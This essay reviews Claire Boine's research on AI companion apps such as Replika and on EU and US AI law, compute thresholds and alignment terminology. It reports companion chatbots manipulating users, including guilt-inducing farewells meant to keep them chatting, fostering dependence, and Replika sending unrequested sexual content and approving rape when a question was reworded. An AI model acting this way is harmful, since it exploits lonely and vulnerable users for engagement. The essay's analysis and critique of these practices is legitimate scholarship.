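Boine's main example of an AI companion is Replika, an app from the American company Luka. Users name a character, choose its gender and appearance, and pick a relationship such as friend, girlfriend, wife or mentor. The character texts, calls, and sends pictures and voice messages. Luka's founder said in August 2024 that over 30 million people had created a character.

For her 2023 study, Boine posed on Replika as a man called John, because about three quarters of users were men, and chose a female "friend". She also tried Anima, a similar app that offered friendship for free and charged for other relationships. She later discussed this pricing model in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *How AI Companions Trap Users Through Addictive Design (with Claire Boine)* (2026). Replika sent her sexually graphic content she had not asked for. It condemned rape when John asked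 about it directly but approved when he reworded the question. When he said he was suicidal, it gave him a link to a hotline. A few conversations can't show how common such failures were, but they suggest that Luka had guarded against certain phrasings more than against the underlying behaviour.

Boine was most concerned about the harm of users becoming dependent on the chatbot. She cites Linnea Laestadius and colleagues, who studied Reddit posts and found users putting the chatbot's needs before their own, encouraged by a character that demanded attention and claimed to have feelings. Boine had noticed that Luka's terms let it change or end the service without notice, and wondered what would happen to dependent users if it did. In February 2023 Luka removed erotic role-play overnight. Many users described grief at losing a partner, and some reported suicidal thoughts. Luka restored the feature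 for existing users after protests. An official at the US Federal Trade Commission contacted Boine to ask about her data.

Three EU laws might have protected these users.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. This rule does little when the service consists of intimate conversation. Users can demand that Luka delete their data, but then they lose the companion, which is what a dependent user fears. Boine sees more promise in the duty to assess risks in advance, since companions involve sensitive data, vulnerable people and new technology. But companies write these assessments themselves, and she found no public record of one for Anima, Chai or Character.AI. The Italian data protection authority found Luka's inadequate. In April 2025 it fined the company €5 million, half the maximum, and ordered it to improve its age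 checks and privacy notice. Those changes may keep children out, but they don't help dependent adults.

**Consumer law.** The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading claims and aggressive selling, including undue influence, if they are likely to change what a consumer decides to buy or use. It fits the Replika case best. Luka marketed the app as a "mental wellness app", and three American non-profits accused it of unsupported health claims, invented testimonials and designs that foster dependence. However, the usual test is how an average, fairly rational consumer would react. The directive gives extra protection to people vulnerable through infirmity, age or credulity, but doesn't mention loneliness. The Commission's guidance is broader and treats vulnerability as dependent on the situation. The directive still offers little against the overnight change, which involved neither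 a sales claim nor pressure to buy. Another EU directive, on digital content, lets consumers cancel if a change makes a service substantially worse, but cancelling doesn't restore the companion.

Boine had expected the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models to cover AI companions. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that set a minimum amount of training computation, and she concluded that companion models fall below it and are not covered. That conclusion is doubtful. She gives the minimum as 10²⁴ operations in one chapter and 10²³ in another, and the guidelines say 10²³. GPT-3, which Replika used until 2021, took about three times that to train, and she gives no figures for the models companions use now. Even if the rules did apply, the basic duties for general-purpose models concern documentation and copyright and would not have helped Replika's users. The Act's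 ban on manipulation could apply to a companion that encourages suicide, since the Commission's guidelines count physical and psychological harm, but it would not apply to a company that simply switches a feature off.

### Why goodbyes matter

Boine's evidence on dependence comes largely from her own tests, press reports and users' online posts. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested one tactic under controlled conditions. They first examined six popular apps, including Replika, Chai and Character.AI. A language model played the user, exchanged a few messages with a companion and then said goodbye. In 43% of 1,200 farewells, the companion replied with a manipulative message. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving, and others hinted at something the user would miss.

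The researchers then tested these tactics on 3,300 American adults in chats set up for the study. Manipulative replies increased activity after people said goodbye, such as the number of messages they sent, by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made them more likely to see the app as manipulative and to say they would stop using it. The experiment shows that the tactics can change behaviour, but not what happens after months of attachment, because the participants had no prior relationship with the chatbot. The largest increase was also from a low baseline, since most people leave soon after a normal goodbye.

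It also shows how the AI Act's threshold of significant harm applies in practice. The messages are visible to users, work partly by annoying them, and serve the company. But a few extra minutes of chat is hardly significant harm, so a single farewell message would probably escape the ban, even if years of them contributed to dependence. The guidelines allow regulators to consider cumulative effects, but someone would have to prove them.

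Some American legal scholars start from family law instead, because they see people as being in a relationship with a companion, not merely using a product. Family law already allows the state to support good relationships and to step in when one becomes abusive or one side has too much power. It also offers a precedent for requiring anyone who provides therapy to have expertise and a licence, which companion makers have not needed. This approach takes attachment seriously, whereas EU law mostly deals with data, sales and products. But a chatbot cannot owe duties as family members can, so those duties would have to fall on the company, much like the duty of loyalty that Hartzog and Richards propose.

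## Professor in Florence and public voice, 2026

By 2026 Boine was an assistant professor in technology law and AI governance at the European University Institute's School of Transnational Governance. The school opened in 2017 and teaches master's students as well as professionals in policy, business, the media and civil society, according to the institute's *Florence School of Transnational Governance*. She was also a visiting research associate at Washington University's law school, where she had held her fellowship.

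Boine's thesis looked for unstated assumptions in EU law. In her 2026 essay *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, published in a Washington University law journal, she extends the idea to geopolitics and adds that a belief can make itself true. For instance, governments that think only force counts adopt suspicious policies and so produce the hostility they expected.

She uses "narrative" both for public comparisons, such as the Cold War, and for experts' working models of how AI develops. This usage is so broad that even a theory based on measurements counts as a narrative, and it is hard to name a policy that no narrative has shaped. Her two case studies, however, are specific enough to check.

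### From a board game to chips and Taiwan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's London company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. More than 200 million people watched. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, too many to search by brute force. It was also one of four arts that scholars in ancient China had to master. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in Wuzhen, China, and the authorities banned live coverage. Two months later China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

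Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who once ran Google China, called the Go matches China's "Sputnik moment" in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, referring to the Soviet satellite whose 1957 launch shocked the United States into its space programme. Boine traces how the comparison entered American policy. In October 2018 *Wired* cited Lee in an article about an "AI Cold War". In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up under the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, wrote that the Go victory had "shocked other nations into action" but not the United States.

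The commission also warned that the country depended on advanced chips from one company, TSMC, in Taiwan, 110 miles from mainland China. Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022, with $52 billion in subsidies for making chips at home. Congress then authorised up to $2 billion a year in military grants for Taiwan from 2023 to 2027.

Boine argues that the Cold War comparison made export controls seem natural and cooperation on safety seem naive. She writes that the Chinese plan never mentioned the United States, and that Canada had published its own strategy four months earlier, also with ambitions to lead. American talk of shutting China out of new technology then gave China a reason to build its own. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh had warned in their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that the language of a race could help to start one.

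### Did the story start the race?

The link between AlphaGo and Chinese policy is fairly well supported. Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military, wrote in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that the Lee Sedol match had led to high-level seminars in China's armed forces. But she told the *New York Times* in 2018 that American AI plans published in 2016 also seemed to have prompted the Chinese strategy. That fits the wording of the strategy, which may not name the United States but describes AI as a new focus of international competition and says that the major developed countries are treating it as a matter of national strength.

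The American half of the story is weaker. Congress created the commission in August 2018, a month before Lee's book came out and two months before the *Wired* article, so neither could have prompted its creation, though they may have influenced the language of its report. The Pentagon had been planning since 2014 to use autonomous systems to keep its lead over China and Russia.

The rivalry over chips also began before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. China set up a national chip fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority in its 2015 industrial plan. In January 2017, President Obama's science advisers warned that Chinese industrial policy threatened American chipmakers. The CHIPS Act was also a response to the pandemic, when shortages of ordinary chips stopped car factories. The United States had been arming Taiwan for decades. The $2 billion was a ceiling on what Congress might later provide.

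To explain China's drive for self-reliance, Boine points to a leaked White House presentation that recommended building a 5G network without China. A clearer warning came in April 2018, when the United States banned American companies from selling parts to the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE, which halted much of ZTE's business.

The Sputnik story therefore probably sharpened a rivalry that already existed. Boine's best evidence would be the October 2022 controls on selling advanced AI chips to China, which were aimed directly at AI, but she mentions export controls only in passing. She was more tentative in an August 2026 podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Our relationship to chatbots (with Claire Boine)*, where she said the two countries might not have been racing for the same thing. China seemed to want AI for industry, while the United States was perhaps rushing towards artificial general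 intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as humans at all cognitive tasks.

### Two ideas of AI in one law

The second case study returns to the AI Act. Boine argues that two groups, which had different ideas of what AI is, each shaped part of it.

| | Algorithmic accountability | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | Programs that classify people or predict their behaviour | Systems that may come to match or exceed humans at every cognitive task |
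| Main harms | Discrimination, secrecy, loss of rights | Catastrophe, including human extinction |
| Closest precedents | Privacy, product safety and consumer law | Nuclear weapons |
| Remedies | Transparency, human oversight, bans on some uses | Safety tests, monitoring of capabilities, perhaps limits on computing power |
| Place in the AI Act | Rules on high-risk uses | Rules on models with systemic risk |

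In their 2023 paper on general-purpose AI, Boine and Rolnick traced the first set of ideas mainly to COMPAS and Cambridge Analytica. The essay adds Amazon's CV-screening tool, which marked down CVs containing the word "women's", and the Dutch tax authority's fraud software, which led to false accusations of childcare benefit fraud against thousands of families, most of them with dual nationality. These examples strengthen her case because hiring and public benefits are both among the Act's high-risk uses.

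The second set of ideas draws on scaling laws, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI set out in January 2020. They found that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as its size, its training data and the computation used to train it increase. In their data, each tenfold increase in computation reduced the error by about 11%. Many people in AI safety concluded that more computation would eventually lead to AGI. When EU lawmakers needed rules for models like ChatGPT, these people proposed computation as a measure of capability, and capability as a measure of risk. The scaling laws support at most the use of computation to measure capability, since they predict a model's error and not the harm it may do.

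Boine is wrong that the three EU institutions were already negotiating the final text when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, which she says left little time to think. Those talks began in June 2023, and the Council had proposed wording on general-purpose systems in November 2021. She also leaves out the story in her thesis of tired negotiators splitting the difference between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations. The two accounts are compatible, since belief in scaling helps to explain why the negotiators counted operations at all, and bargaining explains the number they chose.

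AI companions fit neither part of the Act well. Boine describes a 14-year-old who killed himself after forming a romantic attachment to a character on Character.AI. She argues that the danger came from the product's design, not the size of its model. The Act requires chatbot makers to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but that is little help to those who already know. Hong Wu, a legal scholar at Oxford, reaches a similar conclusion about a wider set of EU laws, including those on medical devices and product liability. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wu on the Duty of Care for Companion AI* (2026), Wu argues that these laws are based on individual rights and product safety, which are a poor basis for addressing the harms of AI companions.

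Boine recommends trust as the alternative story. Richards and others define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects fair treatment. Boine wants companies to earn it by respecting users' interests beyond what the law requires. But a company that profits from dependence has little reason to do so voluntarily, and the essay proposes no rule that would require it.

### What the compute threshold misses

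On Clearer Thinking, Boine said she was "very worried" about the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations for systemic risk. A model with better algorithms might need less computation and be just as dangerous.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) supports her argument. In it, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to predict text at a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a little over two years after a model was trained with 10²⁵ operations, developers could match it with a tenth as many. A fixed threshold will therefore miss models that would once have needed enough computation to exceed it. The first it misses are likely to be smaller models that match the leading ones of a year or two earlier.

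American rules are more exposed to the problem because their threshold, 10²⁶ operations, is ten times higher than the European one. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used that threshold, as does California's 2025 law on frontier models. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed the European threshold but not the American one.

The AI Act can partly compensate for an outdated threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on grounds such as its capabilities or number of users, and can change the threshold without passing a new law. Whether this works depends on officials noticing such a model in time.

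### Companions as an internality

Boine's two podcast interviews of 2026 were mainly about AI companions. The Future of Life Institute Podcast released the first on 12 June, and Clearer Thinking, hosted by Spencer Greenberg, released the second on 19 August.

She and Greenberg distinguished harms by how easily companies could fix them. A chatbot that encourages suicide is malfunctioning, and its maker has strong reason to fix it, whereas one that makes people dependent may be working as planned. Replika sent Boine a message saying it missed her just after she had downloaded it, and later texted her unprompted when she stopped using it.

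Boine considers free apps that charge for extras especially unhealthy. Leaving is easy on the first day but very hard once the user is attached, and few people foresee the change. Economists call this an internality, a harm that people do to their later selves without expecting it. A smoker can at least change brands if the price triples, but someone in love with a particular character can't get that character from another company. She compares the business model to that of a therapist who charges nothing but has to make money from the patient during the session.

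She suggests three remedies, mostly from consumer law. Regulators could ban addictive design, require companies to ask users from time to time whether they want to continue, and stop companies from changing the terms once users are attached.

The first deals most directly with the problem, since it would cover the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues measured. Renewed consent looks weaker because a dependent user would probably click "yes", and it seems at odds with the criticism of consent rules in Boine's own thesis. A freeze on terms might have prevented Replika's overnight change in 2023, but a broad one could also stop a company from removing a feature that turns out to be dangerous.

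Boine now doubts that even a safe AI companion, owned by its user, would be good for people. Drawing on philosophers of love, she argues that love helps both partners grow because each has to deal with someone who sees the world differently. She calls relationships with chatbots narcissistic because a chatbot has no needs and mostly reflects its user. She would change her mind about a sentient AI that could choose whether to be in the relationship.

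Greenberg replied that people have deep relationships with animals that may not be able to love them back, and Boine agreed that an unequal relationship can be fulfilling. Her remaining point is the narrower one that an animal at least has a life of its own. She also compares AI companions with a good human relationship, though some lonely users would otherwise have no relationship at all. She presents her view as a strong intuition, and none of her three remedies depends on it.

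### Who should solve which problem

In AI safety, alignment usually means making a system do what its developers intend. Boine objects to a newer, broader use of the term that also covers biased outputs, attachment to chatbots and social media algorithms that reward anger. A companion chatbot designed to keep lonely people talking to make money is aligned in the narrow sense, because it does what its developers intend.

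Her main concern is what policymakers infer from the word "alignment". On Clearer Thinking, she said that narrow alignment is a fairly new and unsolved technical problem, while bias and attachment are largely social problems, similar to ones governments have dealt with before. Calling them alignment problems suggests that everyone must wait for engineers to solve them. It also leaves engineers to make choices that she thinks voters should make, such as which values a chatbot should favour when they conflict.

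She gives the example of the AI Act, which sets broad requirements and leaves much of the detail to standards bodies, private organisations where companies are heavily represented. Regulators presume that a company that follows the resulting official standards complies with the law. A committee of specialists can therefore decide how much bias is acceptable in a hiring program.

Boine prefers to speak of internalities, which are harms people do to their own later selves, and externalities, which are harms to people outside a transaction, such as pollution. Economists have studied remedies for both. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi, for example, calculated in 2001 that the internalities of smoking could justify a tax of at least a dollar a pack. A tax on each purchase would do little about a free app, but the same reasoning would support limits on design or a right to move an AI companion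 to another provider.

However, economics can also hide political choices. Someone has to decide which costs count and whether a user's attachment is a mistake or a preference, and economists are specialists too. The wider use of "alignment" doesn't always leave out politics, either. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that the hard part is finding principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair. Boine's complaint applies better to officials who hand the whole problem to specialists than to researchers like Gabriel.

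### The lone hero

Boine also criticises the AI safety field for what she calls the lone hero narrative, the idea that a single genius will solve the problem. Newcomers teach themselves, reproduce well-known papers and then work alone. She thinks most of them copy the research plans of a few admired figures, often at the big AI companies, so the field lacks both the coordination of a team and the variety that independent work should produce. She suggests some of these researchers may even be doing unpaid work that the companies should do themselves.

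She would prefer the field to imitate Toyota, known for letting any worker stop the production line when something looks wrong, or the effort to save the ozone layer. Scientists, journalists, governments and international bodies together brought about the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals damaging the layer. The ozone case only partly fits her argument. The effort began with two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, who identified the danger in 1974, and it succeeded partly because industry could develop substitutes.

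Boine said the field most lacked leadership, management and communication skills, and that it needed more lawyers. She acknowledged that she had not surveyed the field. Her view comes from watching organisations fail and from conversations with Patrick Gribbon, who now runs Successif. It also suits Successif's mission, since Successif recruits experienced people from outside technical research, and she recommended the organisation to listeners on the podcast.

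### Is law too slow for AI?

The first question Boine gets from audiences outside law is nearly always why she works on AI law when AI moves so much faster than the law. She rejects the premise and thinks it discourages people from acting. Drawing on Meg Young and Ryan Calo, she argues that governments can move quickly when they consider something urgent. The EU took four years over the AI Act but, she said, less than two weeks to legislate after Russia invaded Ukraine. She also mentioned a US order that Anthropic stop the use of its model Fable, though she did not know whether the order was justified.

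The Ukraine example needs a qualification, because the EU gave refugees temporary protection eight days after the invasion by activating a directive it had passed in 2001 and never used before. Emergencies also make agreement easier, whereas attachment to chatbots builds up gradually and in private. Boine says that people quickly get used to a technology they might have refused if anyone had asked them beforehand. In the essay she cites David Collingridge, who observed in 1980 that regulators cannot foresee a technology's effects while it is new and cannot easily change it once people depend on it.

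Recent laws on AI companions support her more strongly. In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) count twelve American states with such laws. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. In *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that China has also introduced sweeping rules against emotional dependence on chatbots.

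The American laws mostly require companies to disclose that a chatbot is AI, protect minors and respond to users in crisis, and forbid them to present chatbots as licensed professionals. Tobey and colleagues do not include renewed consent or a freeze on terms among the laws' common themes. Legislators have moved fastest on children and suicide, where the harm is easiest to see, and have done less for adults attached to chatbots, whom Boine has studied since 2020.
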